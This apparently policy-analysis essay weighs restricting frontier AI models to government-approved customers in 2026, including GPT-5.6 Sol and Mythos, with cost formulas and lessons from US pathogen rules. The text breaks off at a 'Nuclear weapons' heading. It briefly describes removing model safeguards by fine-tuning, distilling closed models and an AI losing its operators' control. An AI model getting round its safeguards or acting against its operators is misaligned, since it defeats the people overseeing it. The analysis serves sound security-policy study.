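# Restricting advanced AI to approved organisations: how it can be done, whether it can hold, and what it costs

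## What it means to restrict access to advanced AI

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, all of whom the US government had approved. OpenAI called them "trusted partners" and did not name them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the procedure was informal, with OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company started with a small group at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. By 8 July, the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release, according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026).

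The list of 20 was an access restriction, a rule that limits who may train, hold or use a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies restrict access to their own products, and governments can restrict access by law or, as in this case, by asking. The usual aim is to keep dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, away from people who would misuse them, while others keep using the same model for ordinary work. How well this can work depends a good deal on when in a model's life the limit applies.

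### How developers make and run a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Developers collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, then feed it through the network. When the model makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts the weights. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. People in the field measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary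 of the same report.

A second stage, post-training, refines the model using smaller, more specialised datasets and rewards for good answers. It needs fewer chips than pre-training but more human labour. Much of the recent improvement in models has come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so a rule that counts only the operations used in pre-training misses part of what makes a model capable.

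Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it as easily as any other file, and can run the model if they have enough chips. A developer can publish the file, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and customers send requests over the internet, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model. Even the first 20 customers of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, used it through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, and never held the weights.

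Training a frontier model is much harder than using one, so far more people have the means to misuse such a model than to create one. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call this the proliferation problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. A government that wants to limit access can therefore watch a handful of makers, but it must also consider a very large number of possible holders and users.

### Three points at which access can be limited

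Training is the earliest point at which access can be restricted. A developer needs large numbers of chips, which are physical goods that someone must sell, house and power. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, proposed that the US government track the data centres capable of producing frontier models and require their operators to run know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is and how they will use the product. They also wanted developers to obtain a licence before any training run above a set amount of compute. A regulator, the states that control chip sales and the companies that own the data centres would enforce restrictions at this stage.

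A regulator can refuse such a licence or withdraw it during a training run, but cancelling it after the run does not delete the model's weights. Limits on training also become less effective over time. As Fist and colleagues conceded, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so more such models fall below a fixed threshold. Techniques for spreading a training run over many sites have also made developers less dependent on large central facilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

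The next thing to restrict is the model's weights, and the developer is the natural enforcer because at first it has the only copy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators that the company did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft (Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). A government can also set security standards, forbid publication, or name approved operators, the organisations it has cleared to train, hold or run a restricted model. None of these measures helps much after a copy has got out. Anyone who holds a copy can remove the model's safeguards with further training (fine-tuning), which costs very little compared with the original training run, and the developer cannot see what the holder then does.

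Some arrangements fall between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. A developer can send a copy to selected organisations with a software key that expires, or encrypt the weights so that they work properly only with a secret input. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, reviewed such methods and judged them generally weaker than keeping the model on the developer's own servers. A developer that keeps the weights private can still publish them later, but publishing them is almost impossible to reverse.

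The last point is use of the service, where the developer has the most control because every request passes through its computers. It can decide who logs in, for what purposes and how many questions each customer may ask. It can also watch for misuse and cut off an account. A government can act through the developer, and access can be removed or restored quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took two models offline within days of their public release, after a US government directive. It restored one of them, Fable 5, a few weeks later.

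A company that closes a customer's account cannot take back what the model has already produced for them, such as working malicious code. The customer can also use the model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation, which passes on some of the original's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it can spread abilities from closed models to people who never had an account. Query quotas slow it down. Restricting accounts also does not protect a model whose weights are poorly guarded, because someone who steals the weights does not need an account to use the model.

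### Licensing, testing, customer lists and export controls

Public debate about restricting advanced AI often confuses four different measures. One is licensing, which requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. The regulator grants permission on conditions such as risk assessments and outside evaluation. Unless the licence also limits who the customers can be, the developer may sell to anyone.

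In testing before release, officials or outside experts only examine the finished model and report what it can do. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order President Trump signed in June 2026, under which companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Such testing can delay a release and provide evidence for a restriction, but it does not by itself restrict who can use the model.

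A restriction on customers limits who can use a model that already exists. GPT-5.6 Sol was in service on 26 June, and the restriction determined who could use it. Export controls also restrict access, but by border and nationality. They are laws that require a licence to send goods, software or know-how abroad or to foreign nationals, and the US Commerce Department applies them to advanced AI chips. They don't prevent a careless developer from selling to a careless customer in the same country.

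In practice the measures overlap. The June directive to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from using two models, and the company complied by switching both off for everyone, which turned a nationality restriction into a complete withdrawal. OpenAI linked its customer list to the executive order on testing before the order's procedures existed. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the outcome a "de facto" licensing system and notes that it was still unclear in October which models it covered. Because the framework was unpublished, outsiders had trouble telling which of the four measures the government was using.

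### From GPT-2 to the restrictions of 2026

AI developers were holding models back well before governments took an interest. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. It withheld the model because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. Instead, it published a version about one-twelfth the size, followed by larger ones in May and August, which it called staged release. From May it also shared the bigger versions privately with partners in AI and security research. OpenAI admitted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to reduce the number who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

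The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI had handled its decision to withhold the model badly, whether or not the decision was right. It objected in particular that OpenAI had hinted at danger without giving evidence.

The delay produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for their own ideology. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of its full size, and two other teams had chosen to stage their own releases. OpenAI published the full model in November, by which time others had released larger ones. Readers in the Cornell research rated the full model's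 text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version's, so holding back the full model after August had provided little protection.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to be worth misusing. The company expected more misuse as such models became more coherent, and it acknowledged that it could not see every threat. The diffusion lag is the interval between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in one that anyone can obtain. For GPT-2 it was nine months at most, and it lasted that long partly because people who could have made the capability public sooner chose not to.

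OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3, which it offered from 2020 only as a service to users it had approved, partly for commercial reasons. Shevlane named this practice "structured access" and argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. On this view, GPT-2's staged release was not structured access, because OpenAI could not recall any version once it was released, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

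Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show what goes wrong when developers try to control use by withholding information. Its developers feared offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full. Withholding more or less information would not have allowed the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

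An obvious objection to structured access is that the developer decides who gets access to what. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say in what anyone else does. The second point is a fair argument against treating open release as a form of democracy, but it doesn't make a company's private customer list accountable. The first point depends on a public body being willing to set the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the release schemes of this period were all decisions that developers made about their own interfaces.

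In 2023 the debate shifted to what governments should do. Altman told a Senate hearing in May that government intervention would be "critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*), and in written testimony he asked for licensing or registration of models above a capability threshold. Within months, researchers proposed licensing frontier developers.

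Concern about hacking led to the first government restrictions on customers. Anthropic warned in early 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The executive order, the directive to Anthropic and OpenAI's list of 20 all came in June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on the day OpenAI announced its list, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Officials were now approving the names, whereas OpenAI had picked its own partners in 2019, when the concern was fake text. OpenAI maintained that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out an attack from start to finish. In its tests the model found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. The company accepted the list as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent,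 arguing that it kept the best tools from the users, businesses and network defenders who needed them.

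## Deciding whether restriction is worth its cost

A restriction that keeps good tools from network defenders can still be worth having, if it prevents more harm than it causes. The case for expecting this rests on five claims:

1. The model gives real help to people who would do grave harm.
2. Misuse falls when fewer people can use the model.
3. The restriction lasts long enough to matter.
4. Defenders use the time.
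5. The benefits that people go without are smaller than the harm avoided.

A restriction that held for ever could work even if defenders did nothing. Few people expect a restriction on AI to hold for ever, so in practice the argument depends on all five.

### How much models help people do harm

Developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It is harder to establish how much a model would add to what terrorists can already do.

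*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

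This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. However, participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Developers have released much stronger models since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

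Novices do far better with models when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Models seem to be much better at conveying knowledge than manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

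Hacking needs no manual skill. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where a full takeover took 32 steps. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded bank, but many real networks are poorly guarded. The claim that models help attackers is therefore better supported for hacking than for biological weapons.

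### Whether fewer users means less misuse

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get, from sophisticated adversaries, who can steal weights, distil a model through its service or switch to a foreign one. Restriction keeps the model from most opportunists but only delays sophisticated adversaries, and the delay may be short. Just Security, a forum on national security law, reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

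The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Even preventing easy use has some value. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that the software built around a model matters as much as the model, so restricting models alone misses much of the danger. It also notes the objection that the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build such software. If so, restricting models still holds back unskilled attackers, who are the larger group.

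Commey's more awkward result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than ordinary defenders get, if the adversaries find substitutes faster. A spy agency, for example, has ways around a restriction that a town's water utility usually lacks. Commey proves the result for a simple model in which each side has a constant chance per month of finding a substitute. Release isn't necessarily better, because it also gives the opportunists nearly the full benefit at once.

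### Whether defenders use the time

Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders more time to harden their systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Just Security counters that restriction "only buys time", since rivals tend to catch up within months. Both can be right, because how much a few months help depends on how quickly defenders act.

Commey puts this into a formula. Suppose selected defenders get a model first and everyone else gets it τ years later. Defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, and adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ per year. The chance that the defenders finish before either event is

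μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries take three months (λ = 4), a one-year head start works about 11% of the time. A longer one barely helps, because the chance of success cannot exceed one in nine at these speeds. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months and adversaries a little over a year, and the same head start works about 70% of the time. All of these values are illustrative and have not been measured.

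*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why defenders need a head start. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. A better model speeds up both sides, but the attacker still tends to finish first. Withholding the model from everybody gives neither side a lead. In the paper's simulation of the Mythos release, the best policy was to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under public release.

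The 168-day window should not be taken as a recommendation. Five AI-simulated experts supplied the estimates of how fast each side works, and the researchers picked a cost of delay from the range in which the choice of window was not trivial. With one flaw to fix instead of two, the window halves. Their game also has a single defender, who always gets the model, so it leaves out defenders who are not on the approved list.

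Some defenders have now had such a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had specialised in the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, so some of the benefit reached those companies too.

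The evidence on attacks is weaker. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and disclosing more flaws lowers the share even if attackers behave as before. Mosk calls the decline suggestive, and could not observe whether users installed the patches. Anthropic's partners had also found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which were still undisclosed, so the main constraint may now be fixing flaws rather than finding them.

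Glasswing also can't prove whether restricting the model was better than releasing it openly. Mosk measured what firms gained from having the model, but they would have had it under open release too. The comparison also depends on what attackers would have done with Mythos in the same months, which nobody has observed.

### Who goes without

Most organisations lack the resources of Apple or Microsoft. At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), and many mid-sized companies lack the money to keep up. Countries can be in the same position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes states whose adversaries attack with frontier models that their own defenders can't use because of price, infrastructure or another government's export decision.

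Some of this loss is avoidable. Axios reports that the security company Aisle looks for bugs with a mix of proprietary and specially trained open models, at a fraction of the cost of brute-force searches with frontier models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US government give water systems and electric utilities open-source tools, money and technical help, which would reduce the harm a restriction does to them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the industry are instead spending on restricting access while underfunding resilience. Restriction may also concentrate power and weaken competition, and these harms are harder to quantify.

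### What the main positions would restrict, and for how long

The most ambitious proposal came in 2025 from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. One part of their strategy was nonproliferation, which meant keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They relied mainly on deterrence to manage rivalry between great powers. To prevent proliferation, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with attacks. They intended these measures to last indefinitely.

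In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts fears about misuse but rejects restriction as the remedy. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few organisations can do it and a government can watch them. But once someone has reached a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their purposes, so a government that wanted to deny them one permanently would end up policing ordinary computers.

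Her alternative is to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and prepares for it. She welcomes the present lag of months or years before open equivalents of frontier models appear, and would extend it modestly. She wants governments to use that time to train infrastructure operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had earlier urged adaptation for a similar reason in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), because limits on developing and spreading AI become less feasible as more organisations become able to build it.

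One reply is that whoever has the most advanced AI can use it to defend against less advanced systems, so the priority should be keeping the lead. Toner thinks this works in some cases but sees it as one part of adaptation, since someone still has to build and install the defences. She also admits that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast. She disagrees with many supporters of nonproliferation less than it sounds, because when pressed they often turn out to want a delay of only a year or two.

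Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, favour less restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept voluntary testing before release, regard chip export controls as a modest measure and concede that limiting access to advanced systems may help in the short run. They oppose licensing and limits on open-weight models. They worry that each gap in a restriction creates pressure for a stricter one, and that a society relying on a single barrier suffers more when it fails. That danger is real if restriction replaces preparation, but a government could do both.

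The best historical argument for wide access comes from fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. They have found flaws at superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test. The precedent is weaker for Mythos Preview because it can return a working exploit, whereas a fuzzer typically reports a crash that an attacker must still turn into one.

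Security practitioners have made the same case against the 2026 restrictions. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, warns that harsher rules on releases would make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to innovate on behalf of defenders. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* makes a similar argument for open-weight models. In these writers' view, even a short restriction can be counterproductive if the defenders it shuts out would have found and fixed more vulnerabilities than attackers would have exploited.

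Commey tested four policies against 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before release in 31.3%, lasting control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. Lasting control came out best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the range and in 7.7% when he narrowed it. It did best where opportunists would do serious damage and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

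### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows which facts matter. Let H1 be the monthly harm from misuse under open access and H2 the monthly harm under restriction. Let B be the monthly benefits that people forgo, and F the one-off cost of setting the restriction up. After T months the restriction has gained (H1 − H2 − B) × T and cost F, so it pays for itself after

F / (H1 − H2 − B) months.

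If H1 − H2 − B is zero or negative, restriction is never worth its cost. A break-in at a hospital that lacked the restricted model belongs in H2. Including it in B as well would count the same harm against restriction twice.

In an invented example, open access causes 400 million dollars of harm a month. Restriction cuts that to 150 million, but people forgo 150 million a month in benefits, and the scheme costs 600 million to set up. The restriction gains 100 million a month before setup costs, so it breaks even after six months. At that rate, a restriction that lasted about twelve days, as OpenAI's list of 20 did, would gain only 40 million, so it would be worthwhile only if setup cost less than that.

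Now suppose that an equivalent open-weight model appears after three months. The restriction has gained 300 million by then and is still 300 million short of recovering its set-up cost. From that point H2 is as high as H1, and every further month of restriction loses 150 million in forgone benefits. A government that kept the restriction in the hope of recovering the set-up cost would only add to the loss.

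Patching increases the benefit of restriction, because a flaw fixed during the restriction stays fixed afterwards. Let L be the future harm that each month of restriction prevents in this way, which adds to the monthly gain. If L is 50 million, the restriction breaks even after 600 / 150 = 4 months. If L is 100 million, it breaks even after three months, just as the open-weight model arrives. L should count only the harm prevented by repairs that users install and that defenders would not have made in time under open access. Toner's argument depends on the size of L. Mosk's results suggest that L may be substantial for large software firms, but they do not establish its value.

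### Why cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks differ

Restricting a hacking model for a few months is easiest to justify when its first users maintain software that many others run. One patch from Microsoft or Apple can protect millions of machines, and the Glasswing firms found and fixed more flaws. But many others also miss out on large benefits, since almost every organisation has software to defend. This favours a short restriction that gives many defenders access and ends once the most important repairs are in place.

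Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take years, unlike software updates, so a delay of a few months gives little lasting protection. But few organisations outside research and medicine need help building viruses, so a narrow restriction on that ability could last longer at less cost. The harm is hard to estimate. Suppose, with another invented figure, that expected harm under restriction is 100 million dollars a month, and that open access would change it in proportion to its effect on novices' success in the laboratory. Using the range that Hong and colleagues found, harm under open access would be anywhere from 74 million to 262 million dollars a month. Restriction would be pointless at the lower end, but the upper end could justify a good deal of it. The range also doesn't account for the chance that one success in thousands of attempts causes a pandemic.

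Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Restricting access to approved organisations does little to prevent this, because they run the same model. Mythos Preview became able to hack as its reasoning about code and its autonomy improved, although Anthropic did not train it to do so. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, the UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that a second developer's model could also complete the simulated network attack, and suggested that such skills may be a by-product of general progress. Neither test shows that a model would act against its operators, but a developer can evidently produce a dangerous ability without intending to. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) therefore argues that safeguards should cover risky non-public uses as well as public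 releases.

Toner leaves loss of control out of her case for adaptation, because people have long experience of adjusting to dangerous tools but no experience of adjusting to machines more capable than themselves. Restriction is also more practical against loss of control than against terrorists, because the systems of most concern are at the frontier, and only a few organisations have enough chips to build them. It would have to cover training and what developers do with their own models. The break-even rule helps little with this risk, because the harm from a permanent loss of control can't sensibly be expressed as a monthly figure.

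## What earlier nonproliferation regimes achieved

Nobody yet knows how long a restriction on AI will hold or how much harm it will prevent. But governments have spent decades restricting dangerous germs, bomb material, encryption software and satellite signals, and several of those efforts left usable records. The US scheme for laboratories that hold dangerous germs is the closest match to a list of approved AI operators, because the government decides which organisations and people may have something that nearly all of them want for good reasons.

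### How the United States approves laboratories

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. He faxed the supplier a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory. Staff there became suspicious only when he called to complain about slow delivery and described his planned experiments. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that no law prevented Harris from owning plague, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead.

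Congress responded in 1996 by telling health officials to list the most dangerous agents and control them. The first rules covered only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent, so a laboratory that just kept an old stock did not have to register. This gap became obvious in 2001, when somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists. The FBI asked for the names of all laboratories holding the bacterium, but the list it got was probably incomplete. Congress then extended the rules to possession and use. A registry of AI customers would have the same gap if it recorded who buys access but not who already holds a copy of the weights.

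The Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together, has applied the fuller rules since 2003. A laboratory applies for registration, naming the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Officials inspect the site and, if it complies, issue a certificate that covers only that work and lasts up to three years. Changes need an amendment, and officials approved 960 of these in 2024, about four for each of the 230 registered organisations. More than half altered an existing description of work.

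New applicants can wait years. Officials considered 15 applications in 2024, only three of which had arrived that year. They approved seven, including one submitted in 2019. Some of the delay may come from building and equipping laboratories rather than from paperwork, but a start-up could not wait five years for permission to use an AI model.

Everyone who will handle an agent also needs personal clearance, which lasts three years. The FBI checks records for a fixed set of disqualifications, including a serious criminal charge or conviction, unlawful drug use, committal to a mental institution and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Nationals of states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism are also disqualified, unless they are permanent residents. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country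 unlawfully. The low number of refusals could mean that the check deters unsuitable people from applying, or that a search of records finds very little.

At first the same controls applied to every agent on the list, and scientists complained that this made work on the milder ones needlessly hard. After a presidential order in 2010, officials put 13 agents, including anthrax, Ebola virus and smallpox, in a stricter tier. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep reassessing it. They must also train staff to report suspicious behaviour and put three physical barriers between an intruder and the agent.

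A laboratory needs officials' permission before each transfer. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organisation, or up to five years in prison, according to *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials can also suspend or revoke a registration. In 2024 they carried out 196 inspections, referred one organisation for possible fines and passed 14 matters to the FBI, but did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

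The penalties in earlier cases were mostly small. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the health department inspector general's record of penalties, lists a Missouri company that paid $110,000 to settle allegations including three unauthorised transfers. Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million for safety failures, the largest fine up to 2008, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). By then its biodefence laboratories had been shut for seven months, which probably hurt the university more than the fine did. Fines of this size would not deter a leading AI developer, so a similar scheme for AI would have to rely on suspension.

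### What the laboratory rules achieved

Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases, but none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one of the 88 reported losses, a sample destroyed at a shipping company's facility. There were 3,412 transfers in those years. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

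This is a good record, but it has two weaknesses. The reports come from the laboratories themselves, and a thief can take a speck of bacteria and grow more without leaving a vial missing. There is also no comparable count from before the rules, so nobody knows how many thefts the rules prevented.

The rules also cover only part of the supply. Smallpox no longer circulates, so controlling the remaining stocks matters a great deal. But Morse notes that people with some training can isolate many other listed agents from nature. In 2024 laboratories sent officials 1,484 notices that they had identified a listed agent in diagnosis, verification or proficiency testing. The programme was built to control material, and it does much less to control information. Anthrax, plague and the rest also exist as genetic sequences, which people can copy and send like any other data. *Biosecurity in the age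 of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, says the programme covers only whole genomes, which leaves out shorter dangerous sequences.

### What they cost research

Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated the cost of the 2001 and 2002 laws by counting scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola virus published before and after them. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control. Anthrax research produced 17 papers per million dollars of US funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to 6. The team concluded that research on listed agents had become perhaps two to five times as expensive, according to *News Scan* (2010) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

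The control also fell, from 26 papers to 17, so papers were getting more expensive even where the rules did not apply. After adjusting for that, anthrax research became about 3.7 times as expensive per paper and Ebola research about 1.5 times. Even these figures may be too high. Morse objects that the study ignored the type of research being done and the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Biodefence funding also grew after 2001, and a sudden increase in funding probably produces fewer papers per dollar at first under any rules.

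Scientists published more papers on both agents each year, new authors entered the field, and more institutions took part. Contrary to the team's expectation, research did not centralise around a few gatekeepers. But many of the newcomers soon left, and American anthrax researchers worked less with foreign colleagues. Researchers the team interviewed complained about paperwork and slow transfers. Even so, 93.4% of investigators in a later survey agreed that these agents should be regulated.

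Approval schemes may still concentrate a field. In this case, the US government was paying for far more anthrax research while restricting who could do it. A restriction on AI models would need a similar offset, such as public money to help researchers and small companies get through the approval process.

### Insiders and accidents

Approving organisations keeps most outsiders away from dangerous material but does much less to prevent misuse by insiders. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that the spores came from a batch labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had created and maintained the batch. The department found that he had posted the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could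 charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

The scientific evidence is weaker than the department's conclusion suggests. A committee of the US National Research Council found that the spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in the flask, but that investigators had not properly explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). It did not consider the rest of the case against Ivins and offered no view on his guilt.

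If the department is right, the attacker was someone any approval scheme would probably have accepted. The personal background checks were introduced only after the attacks, and they might not have stopped him. They cover such things as convictions and committals, but many of the warning signs investigators later described were in his emails and in what he told other people. Officials had this case in mind when they wrote the stricter rules on insiders.

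Having few holders helped the investigation. When genetic tests pointed to one flask, investigators could concentrate on the people with access to it. They also cleared Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute who had been publicly known as a suspect since 2002. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so stolen weights would be harder to trace unless the developer had marked each holder's copy.

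Approved laboratories also have accidents. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent other laboratories anthrax that it wrongly believed it had killed, though nobody was infected. Between 2004 and 2015 it made 575 shipments of live bacteria to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) shows that 106 of the 194 had received their samples from another recipient. A commercial laboratory in Maryland, not an inspector, discovered the problem when it tested a shipment and found live bacteria, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

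Dugway was not the only case. The programme knew of 10 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which a laboratory had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and the auditors found 11 more. The programme's reporting forms had no question about such failures. It also failed to refer two incidents at the health department's own laboratories for enforcement. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) points out that the programme is part of the same departments that run some of the laboratories it inspects. In Britain, an independent safety agency inspects such laboratories.

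An AI developer runs a similar risk when it publishes a smaller or safer version of a model, believing the dangerous abilities are gone. If its tests missed them, a list of approved operators gives no protection, because the developer will not think the list applies.

### Nuclear weapons

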